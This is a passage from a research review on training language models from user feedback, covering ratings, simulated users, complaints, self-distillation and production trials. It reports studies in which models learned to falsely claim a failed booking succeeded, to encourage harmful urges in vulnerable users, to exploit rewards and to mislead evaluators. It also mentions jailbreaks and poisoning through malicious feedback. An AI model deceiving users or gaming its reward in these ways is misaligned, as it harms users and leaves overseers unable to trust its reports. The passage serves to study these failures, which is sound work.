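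The model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, and training on it produced more hearts. But hearts were a poor measure of answer quality. Han and colleagues also found that the model was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

Models can learn worse behaviour if some users reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model reported it. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another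 task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and only 2% of them gave good ratings when it encouraged those urges. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The safeguards had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful examples from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying but did more to steer users away from booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to improve the chatbot therapist, even when it made up 75% of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change.

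Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but not how common that feedback is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) later examined user ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. Where a distortion had actually occurred, the share was above average if it affected beliefs but well below average if it affected values or actions. One explanation is that people often come to regret what they did, but don't know when a belief they hold is false.

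### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor concede that reward hacking is a greater risk in real use, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work are "less forgiving" than a simulation, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model.

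The results depend on whether the reward captures what users want, and the evidence is mixed. Real users gave more heart reactions to the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, and they liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Cursor discovered Composer's needless questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, not from a fall in the reward.

The argument is strongest for faults that get in the user's way, such as code that crashes, because a programmer will delete the code and retention will fall. It is weakest for errors that users overlook, as the physicians did with two thirds of the flawed drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment. In the case of the nightly report that crashes when an account has no removal date, suppose that 70% of users keep a proper repair, which changes several files, and 90% keep a one-line patch that fills in an invented date. A reward for retention would favour the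 patch by 20 percentage points, so training would teach the agent to prefer hidden errors of this kind.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar effect with real evaluators. They rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, then gave students ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. In a reading task, evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often after training.

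This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found serious bugs, including one that cut off part of the text the model needed to answer. When they fixed these for one version of the reading task and used a newer model, training greatly improved the model's accuracy, reversing the original result. They didn't repeat the programming experiment, but about 35% of its prompts had been cut short too. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it may learn only to be persuasive.

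Measuring retention over a longer period would catch more hidden errors because more of them would have time to surface, but training also needs fresh data. Composer's users typically respond within an hour. If Cursor waited 30 days to see which edits survived, a model that changes every five hours could have gone through 144 versions by then. Even that wait might miss the records lost to the DELETE command, which might not be discovered until an audit months later. A developer could still use long-term retention to check old versions for problems, even if the data arrived too late for training.

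Jackson and colleagues expect some of this tension to ease as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That helps only if users can judge the result, and a longer task gives them more to check.

### Simulated users

Developers can also train an agent with a language model that simulates the user. This method costs little, allows the same task to be repeated many times, and puts nobody at risk from a half-trained agent. Cursor objects that a simulated user introduces its own errors.

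Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured those errors. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers who asked the same agent for help with flights and online orders. The simulated customers were more polite, volunteered more information and complained less when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. They also looked closely at GPT-5.1 as a judge and found that it rated the quality of the conversations higher than people did.

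The results of the automatic check also differed from people's judgments. The check marks a task as done if the final database matches the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the failed tasks successful, and a third of the passed ones at best partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check is too narrow because, for example, it can't recognize a correct refusal. Some of the disagreement could equally come from people not noticing that the agent had entered the wrong data.

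The test of a training method is how well the resulting agent does with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a model that was only prompted to act like a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

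Fine-tuning doesn't always make a simulator more realistic. The four specialized simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study resembled people less than the best general models did, probably because they were worse at following complicated instructions about who to play. Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages also still requires logs from real users.

Agents can also learn to ask unnecessary questions from simulated users, as Composer did from real ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam on tasks where a simulated user held back some necessary information, so the agent had to ask for it. Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI reduced the problem by adding two automatic graders. One penalized unneeded content, such as superfluous follow-up questions, and the other penalized replies that withheld an answer,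 for example by asking for clarification instead. Reflection AI set the size of each penalty based on how often the grader agreed with human labels.

Composer and Beam came to ask too many questions, and Meta's chatbot asked half as many as before. In each case, the change resulted from how the developer had set up the rewards or tasks, not from what users needed to be asked. Reflection AI regards fresh human judgements as its main defence against such drift. Every two weeks, it paid people to rate the latest versions' answers to 200 to 300 prompts, then used the ratings to recalibrate its automatic judges. An early training run without a strong enough judge improved at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward.

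## Corrections given in words

Many users never edit the agent's work but write "that is not what I meant" and let the agent try again. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users pushed back like this far more often than they rewrote the work by hand. A trainer can't use a complaint as a target for SFT, because it comments on the answer without containing a better one. Researchers also disagree about whether training on complaints improves a model at all.

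### What a complaint contains

Suppose the programmer had left the DELETE command alone and written, "No, we have to keep those records for the auditors." This message includes the reason for the correction, which the UPDATE command didn't include. With that reason, a model could also work out what to do with old invoices. But the programmer hasn't mentioned the deleted_at column, so the agent could comply by setting a flag or by copying the accounts to an archive before deleting them, and the firm's software might support neither. A programmer who mistypes a column name in a command also gets an error message, but nothing checks a complaint for mistakes before it goes into the log.

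Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort negative feedback into four kinds:

| Kind | What the programmer might write | What a trainer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I meant remove them from the customer list" | A clearer request |
| Make aware with correction | "Wrong, fill in deleted_at instead" | The error and the fix |
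| Make aware without correction | "That's wrong" | Only the fact that there is an error |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure this is safe?" | A doubt, which may be unfounded |

The labels are open to interpretation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same four labels, but its clarification category covers requests for information that the answer left out.

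Even a vague complaint can help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to difficult questions and asked two models to improve the answers. In one of their illustrations, a command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition, so it deletes every account. The table shows how many more errors the models fixed with feedback than without it, in percentage points:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
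|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | 9 | 32 |
| What the error is | 6 | 17 |
| Only that there is an error | 3 | 10 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, gained less because it already fixed 86% of the errors without help.

### How common feedback is

Liu and colleagues labelled by hand which follow-up messages in 109 conversations contained feedback. In the conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The rest came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly testing chatbots against each other, and 43 of their 74 second messages contained feedback.

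The rate is lower in a larger count. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, and 36% of follow-ups retried an earlier request and included feedback. Even this definition is generous. In one of their examples, a user who received 20 ideas for summer camp themes asked for 20 more, this time creative ones. That request shows what the user wants, but it is hardly evidence of a mistake.

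Praise is rare, at 1.25% of all messages in Jin and colleagues' count, and it can be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of them were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones. Complaints don't seem to have the opposite problem of punishing models for rightly refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints were about poor answers.

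Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

### The dispute over whether complaints help

Liu and colleagues took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again. In one version it started from scratch, and in the other it saw the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 new answers of each type. The table shows the results for WildChat:

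| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it gave much worse scores than starting from scratch. The pattern was similar with the LMSYS-Chat-1M data, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score didn't improve either.

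Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. This is plausible because the training target depends on something missing from the request, as with the UPDATE command and the audit rule.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They took 1,000 real complaints and had the same two models revise the criticized answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint.

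They then looked only at cases where the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem and the revision made without it had not. The judge wasn't shown the complaint, so it had to notice the problem itself. It chose the fixed answer in just 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges favour polished style and tend to miss the errors that AI models can't fix alone. In a test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

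The results on real complaints are less secure than those on planted errors. An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The experiment left out the rest, such as a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan. People also often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The check tests whether a revision addresses the complaint, so it favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint, even if the complaint was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that complaints improve later answers.

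Biased judges can explain only part of Liu and colleagues' results. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model that couldn't see the user's complaint preferred the answers that used it in only 19% of comparisons, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would predict, but the figure was still only 48% when the reward model could see the complaint. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks without seeing any complaints, yet it scored the models trained on complaints higher on one and lower on the other, WildBench. A more likely cause of the lower score is that Liu and colleagues did not remove personal complaints, so the models learned some users' wishes as if everyone shared them.

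### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, turn complaints into preference pairs. They call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), although its training method is DPO. For each complaint:

1. The model rewrites its earlier answer to take account of the complaint.
2. A language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five preferences, which form the user's *persona*.
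3. Filters remove pairs that look unreliable, including those where a reward model scores the rewrite below the original.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the persona added to the context.

In the database example, the original is the DELETE statement and the rewrite is whatever the agent writes after reading about the auditors. The model isn't shown the complaint during DPO, so the persona is its only source of information about which users' firms keep records for audit. CIPHER's descriptions could provide similar information.

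They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildChat and compared the method with a version in which the model rewrote its answers from scratch. On held-out conversations, OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
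| Rewrites using the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the complaints. The complaints added 5.7 points on the test with real users' conversations, or 7.6 when the models also saw a persona during the test, but about one point or less on the two standard benchmarks. In a small study, ten people preferred the fully trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

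With filtering, training on complaints improved the results by 23.4 points on the users' conversations and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unclear requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict what the user asked for earlier. But if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about AI judges, filtering with a reward model may also remove rewrites that fix problems the model can't detect. This loss might not show up in the results, since AI judges scored those too.

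DPO on the pairs worked better than SFT on the rewrites alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to SFT never showing the model a bad answer. Training on conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only ten users.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they replaced them with Llama's while keeping the users' messages. A complaint about a mistake in ChatGPT's answer could therefore follow a Llama answer that didn't contain the mistake, which may have made the complaints less useful for training.

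In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed to the first wrong step in each of 10,000 solutions without explaining how to fix it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. These users were unusually reliable, though, because their comments came from labels from human experts.

### Scoring the earlier answer token by token

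Self-distillation needs no rewrite. The model reads the complaint, goes back to its earlier answer, and works out how likely it would now be to write each token. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give token i of the answer the score

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}$$

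where o is the user's next message. Training then treats A_i as a separate reward for each token. A token that looks worse in hindsight gets a negative score and becomes less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds that water is wet, and the user objects. With the objection in its context, the model still assigns a high probability to YES but a low probability to the words after it, so training discourages only those words.

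For the DELETE command and the complaint about the auditors, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| FROM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| users | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| WHERE | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the first word. A reward of −1 for the whole command would also have penalized the correct table name and condition.

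However, the method can score only the positions in the old answer. It can make the model less likely to begin with DELETE, but the old command has no place where deleted_at should go, so the model doesn't learn to write that column name. To learn it, the model would have to attempt an UPDATE later and receive another complaint. An edit or a good rewrite gives the model the name immediately.

Self-distillation has the same difficulty with missing information as SFT, because it changes how the model responds when it hasn't seen the complaint. The model can learn to follow the instruction in the question about water because it was already in the request, but the duty to keep records was not in the request. By Lv and colleagues' rough count, nearly 60% of corrections in coding sessions concerned context that the agent had lost, so it may be fairly common for a correction to concern information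 the agent had already been given.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealized assumptions, the average score for a whole answer equals the user's reward for it minus a normalizing term. Because that term also depends on the answer, an answer the user likes better won't necessarily get a higher score.

They trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that others had selected for signs of feedback. These gave about 50,000 combinations of context, answer and next message. For comparison, they trained one model on 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

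| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on all five tests when the conversations are selected. Results were more uneven for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 while its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The answers in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Imitating them through SFT did not help, and it cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

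Self-distillation seems to depend less on filtering than RLHI does, probably because an irrelevant message hardly changes the probabilities. When a user asked for help with an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the scores for the email were close to zero. A relevant but mistaken message would still affect training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Self-distillation can also change a model quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges.

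### Complaints and edits as hints

What the model reads before it scores its answer affects how well training works. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback. Average accuracy was 19.7% with a reward for correct final answers, 30.6% with self-distillation using a complete reference solution, and 35.8% with self-distillation using a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt. The critique's 5-point lead over the reference solution is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and the figures come from each method's best point during training.

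The token scores suggest why the critique might work better. A reference solution uses different wording and notation, so the model rated even its own correct steps as unlikely and penalized them. The critique copied the correct steps word for word and replaced only the wrong one, which concentrated the penalty around the error. When the critique stated that the steps were correct without copying them, the penalties spread over the whole solution again.

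A user's edit resembles the successful critique in form, since it usually keeps what was right and changes the rest. This suggests giving the model the edited version to read before it scores its answer, perhaps with the user's explanation. A short complaint or a complete rewrite by the user might spread penalties over correct text. But Kara and Ersoy used an AI critic with access to the reference solution, and nobody seems to have run this comparison with real edits and complaints.

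### Adding tool and screen results

An agent also gets responses from software. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines these with users' replies to train agents, including the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, while people are using them. It treats whatever follows an action as feedback on that action, whether a user's message, a command's output, a test result or a change on the screen.

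A judge model reads each action and the response that followed, then rates the action +1, −1 or 0. This rating becomes the reward for the whole action. If the response also indicates what the agent should have done, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The agent then rescores its action with the hint in its context, as in self-distillation. The training loss is the sum of a reward term and a hint term, so an action without a useful hint still contributes through its reward.

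Hints can make training unstable by changing some probabilities drastically. Wang and colleagues therefore limit each token's score. With their limit of 1 for personal agents, the −3.0 for DELETE would become −1. They also generate three hints and choose the one that least changes the agent's list of its four most likely tokens at each position. The hint term covers only tokens on that list, so a hint can't teach the agent a word it would almost never have produced.

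They tested the method with three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before the agent met a user's wishes unprompted three times in a row:

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
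| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Written memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints worked better together than either alone. But with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than keeping written notes about the user's wishes and leaving the model unchanged. The wishes were also simple enough for a program to check, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens. In a test with a larger model, it took 16.1 sessions with randomly chosen hints, about the same as with no hints (15.8), so the benefit depended on choosing them well.

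For tasks with a checkable outcome, Wang and colleagues added the judge's votes on each step to the final reward. This raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve mathematics problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a computer through its screen. The second agent was tested on tasks from its training set, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

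Software responses lack important information in the cases where user feedback is most valuable. The DELETE command would run without an error, so the judge might well vote +1. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that such a response records what an action did but doesn't specify a better one. An explanation in words can help. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), the model scored 4.5 points lower when it was given only the immediate result of each step than when it was also given the final outcome and a written diagnosis. Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis.

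A user who knows about the audit can supply that explanation, but a system that learns from every reply also learns from users who are wrong or malicious. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could "poison" the model and call for stronger filtering. The risk is greater when many people share one model, because one user's false complaint can change the answers everyone else gets.

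## The evidence from production trials

The main evidence from live use is the trial Dong and colleagues ran at Tencent. Acceptance rose sharply, and with millions of requests a day, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial can't show that corrections caused the increase, and other companies have reported sizeable gains without training on corrections.

### Echo's five months

Dong and colleagues started from the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, and pre-trained it further on 500 billion tokens of code. Their baseline was a version fine-tuned only on static human data. Over five months, more than 10,000 programmers a day at Tencent Cloud used successive versions fine-tuned on 50,000 samples of users' final code. They also deployed the model to users outside the company. They measured the acceptance rate and the "generation rate", the share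 of the code in a session that the AI wrote.

| Users and measure | Static baseline | Echo | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, acceptance rate | 25.7% | 35.7% | +39% |
| Tencent, AI-written share | 35.2% | 38.3% | +9% |
| Outside users, acceptance rate | 25.01% | 37.55% | +50% |
| Outside users, AI-written share | 36.05% | 40.58% | +13% |

The results for outside users suggest that the model didn't just pick up the habits of Tencent's programmers. But they also make it less likely that the gain came from firm-specific knowledge like the audit rule. Outside users don't work under Tencent's rules, yet their acceptance rate rose at least as much. The model probably learned something more general, such as when to make a suggestion and how long to make it. (The two versions of the product record use slightly differently, so the 39% and the 50% aren't strictly comparable.)

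In a separate test, Dong and colleagues varied the number of Python samples from 30,000 to 200,000. They scored the models by BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words an output shares with a reference text. The score rose with more data and did not plateau, apart from some outliers that they blame on unstable training. They conclude that users provide an "inexhaustible" source of improvement. But more data of almost any relevant kind would tend to raise the score, and they did not run the same test with static data. The reference texts also came from real use of the product, which gives an advantage to a model trained on similar text.

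### Better suggestions or fewer of them

Acceptance rose much more than the AI-written share. The two are roughly related by

$$\text{AI-written share} \approx \frac{\text{text suggested} \times \text{acceptance rate}}{\text{all code written}}$$

Of every 1,000 characters of code at Tencent, the AI wrote 352 with the baseline model and 383 with Echo. The baseline had an acceptance rate of 25.7%, so it had to suggest about 1,370 characters to get 352 accepted. Echo had a rate of 35.7%, so it had to suggest about 1,070 to get 383 accepted. Echo therefore seems to have suggested 22% less text for the same amount of code, through fewer suggestions, shorter ones or both.

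This is still an improvement, because users rejected about a third less text. But a model could achieve much of that reduction by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, as Cursor's Tab may have done. Echo's training data would encourage this, since one sample in eleven taught the model to write nothing and a teacher model shortened the other targets. Dong and colleagues don't report how many suggestions users saw. The caption of their results table defines an average suggestion length, but the table doesn't include it.

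The same calculation gives very different results for different programming languages among the outside users:

| Language | Acceptance rate | AI-written share | Implied change in text suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 28.6% to 38.3% | 31.8% to 39.0% | −9% |
| Go | 31.1% to 42.9% | 37.4% to 44.1% | −14% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 27.3% to 40.7% | 41.4% to 46.5% | −25% |
| Python | 24.8% to 41.8% | 41.3% to 46.8% | −33% |
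| C and C++ | 25.3% to 39.4% | 47.7% to 49.0% | −34% |

In Java, the AI-written share of code rose by 22%, which fewer unwanted suggestions alone can't explain. In C and C++, acceptance rose by more than half but the AI-written share rose by only 3%, so most of the change there could come from fewer unwanted suggestions. These estimates are rough because they assume that accepted and rejected suggestions are equally long and that the AI-written share counts only code completions.

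The acceptance rate can even fall when a tool contributes more code. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) compared two completion models in JetBrains code editors, a small one on the user's own machine and a much larger one in the cloud. Go programmers accepted 42% of the small model's suggestions and 38% of the large one's, but completion produced 37% of their code with the small model and 46% with the large one.

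### What else changed during the trial

Dong and colleagues kept changing the pipeline during the five months, but the training set stayed at 50,000 samples. The steady rise in acceptance therefore came from better processing or from something outside the training data, not from collecting more corrections.

Some of that processing could have helped any dataset. The teacher model determined how much code went into each suggestion, so Echo learned partly from the teacher's choices as well as from the users' code. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the static baseline's data was trimmed and its mix of samples tuned in the same way. If not, the two datasets differed in how carefully they were prepared as well as in age.

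The editor may also have changed. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, show how much this can matter. With the model held fixed, they stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion a second time, and users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. In another test, they turned off a feature that shows the start of a suggestion while the rest is still arriving, and users accepted 10% fewer. They made 113 changes to the editor while developing the model. Dong and colleagues don't report whether CodeBuddy's editor changed during their trial, or whether they kept some users on the static baseline throughout, which would have ruled out this explanation.

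The most useful missing comparisons are with a model trained on 50,000 fresh static samples, trimmed and mixed in the same way, and a model trained on the same number of samples from sessions in which users corrected nothing. Without them, the result supports Echo's method as a whole, but not the claim that the corrections are what make it work.

### Gains from other kinds of data

GitHub released three new versions of its model for predicting a programmer's next edit in 2025. Each figure comes from an A/B test against the version then in use:

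| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The last column assumes that GitHub calculates acceptance per suggestion shown, which it doesn't state. On that assumption, users accepted as many suggestions after the May release as before it, and slightly fewer after the November release. Users still saw many fewer unwanted suggestions after both releases, and GitHub had meant the May version to offer suggestions less readily. Only the April release seems to have increased the number of AI edits that went into users' code.

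GitHub trained these models on volunteers' recordings and with an AI grader. It also shortened the prompts and made the models faster. Acceptance rose by 23% and 27%, less than Echo's 39%, but GitHub got these gains without training on its customers' corrections.

Training on static data can also teach a model when to stop. Pavlichenko and colleagues trained Mellum, a model with 4 billion parameters, on public code, without any user edits. During fine-tuning, the passage the model had to fill in was at most 700 characters long and usually ended at a natural boundary, such as the end of a loop or function. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of its own outputs, ranked by another language model. On their benchmark of realistic completions, the share that exactly matched the original code rose from 18% to 43%. Fine-tuning alone cut the average suggestion from about 16 lines to 7 or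 8. In production, users accepted between 30% and 38% of a similar model's suggestions, depending on the language.

The companies differ in how they decide when to show a suggestion, so we can't conclude that Mellum is as good as Echo. But Mellum's figures suggest that a model trained on static data can do better than the 25.7% of Dong and colleagues' baseline. Pavlichenko and colleagues expect user data to improve their model further, but leave that to future work.

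Zeta2 helps separate the value of real contexts from the value of real corrections, because Zed trained it on contexts from users but targets from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its acceptance rate was 30% better than the previous model's, a gain approaching Echo's, without training on users' corrections.

That comparison is also confounded. Zeta2 responded faster, received a more detailed history of recent edits and had access to the definitions of nearby code. It started from a newer base model too, but on the same training data the new base raised acceptance by only about 1%. Zed has not said how many suggestions each model showed. It also hasn't published a version of Zeta2 trained on users' own text, so nobody knows whether corrections would have added to the 30%.

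### What random assignment can and can't settle

Gong and colleagues, at Microsoft, ran the most carefully reported trials. They wanted one model to replace the three that Copilot had used to complete code, make nearby edits and make distant edits. For each candidate, they randomly assigned users of the VS Code editor to the new or the existing version, usually for at least a week. They compared the two groups on 12 measures, including how many of the characters each user accepted were still in place 30 seconds and five minutes later.

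Measuring how many characters users kept exposed a problem that counting acceptances had not. When the final model replaced the existing models with no changes to the editor, users saw 7.7% more suggestions and accepted about as many as before (a 2.9% rise, well within the margin of error). But they kept 13.3% fewer characters after 30 seconds and 11.6% fewer after five minutes. After four changes to the editor, the loss at 30 seconds was only 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

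Short suggestions may have been part of the cause. Gong and colleagues had earlier suspected that users accepted a promising start and then rewrote it because the rest was missing. They added longer examples and a grader for completeness, which raised the average insertion from 38 to 59 characters, but retained text still fell with several later candidates. The same could happen with Echo, because its trimmed targets could make suggestions easier to accept while leaving less code in place, and Dong and colleagues did not measure retention.

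Retained characters are a better measure than acceptances, but the figure is a total for each user, so longer suggestions raise it even if users keep the same proportion. Five minutes is also far too short for most bugs to appear.

With 12 measures, some will change by chance. If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is

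$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.4%. The 13.3% drop in retained characters passes this stricter threshold. The 10.1% drop in dismissed suggestions, one of the headline results for the final system, does not (p = 4.5%). The correction also doesn't account for the number of models tried. Gong and colleagues completed tests of 20 candidates, which made 240 comparisons. About 12 of these would pass the 5% threshold even if no candidate differed from its control. They also note that choosing a winner by its test results tends to exaggerate how good it is.

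None of the offline scores had a statistically significant correlation with the live results after correction. The best predictor was a test in which an AI judge examined new suggestions for situations where users had already accepted or rejected an older one. Models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the two stages of the project. With at most ten models in each stage, the second correlation is compatible with no relationship.

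Other offline tests did worse. Accuracy on a standard test of multi-line code completion had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.36 with retained characters. Scores on a set of recorded editing scenarios rose with both suggestions shown and suggestions dismissed, so they may partly have measured how often a model made suggestions. Gong and colleagues didn't test BLEU, but their results are a reason not to assume that the rising BLEU scores in Echo's Python test would mean more useful suggestions.

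### Trials outside coding

The 2026 experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison used hospital discharge summaries. Jeong and colleagues took 5,821 hospital stays from a public dataset and had three small models draft a summary of each. GPT-5.5 then edited every draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. They fine-tuned each model once on all the edits and once with the edits that the patient's earlier records didn't support undone, using the same records as input both times.

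This is what happened when they trained on all the edits:

| Model | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms | Accuracy against the records (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 to 0.359 | 2.32 to 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 to 0.380 | 3.39 to 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 to 0.363 | 2.92 to 1.95 |

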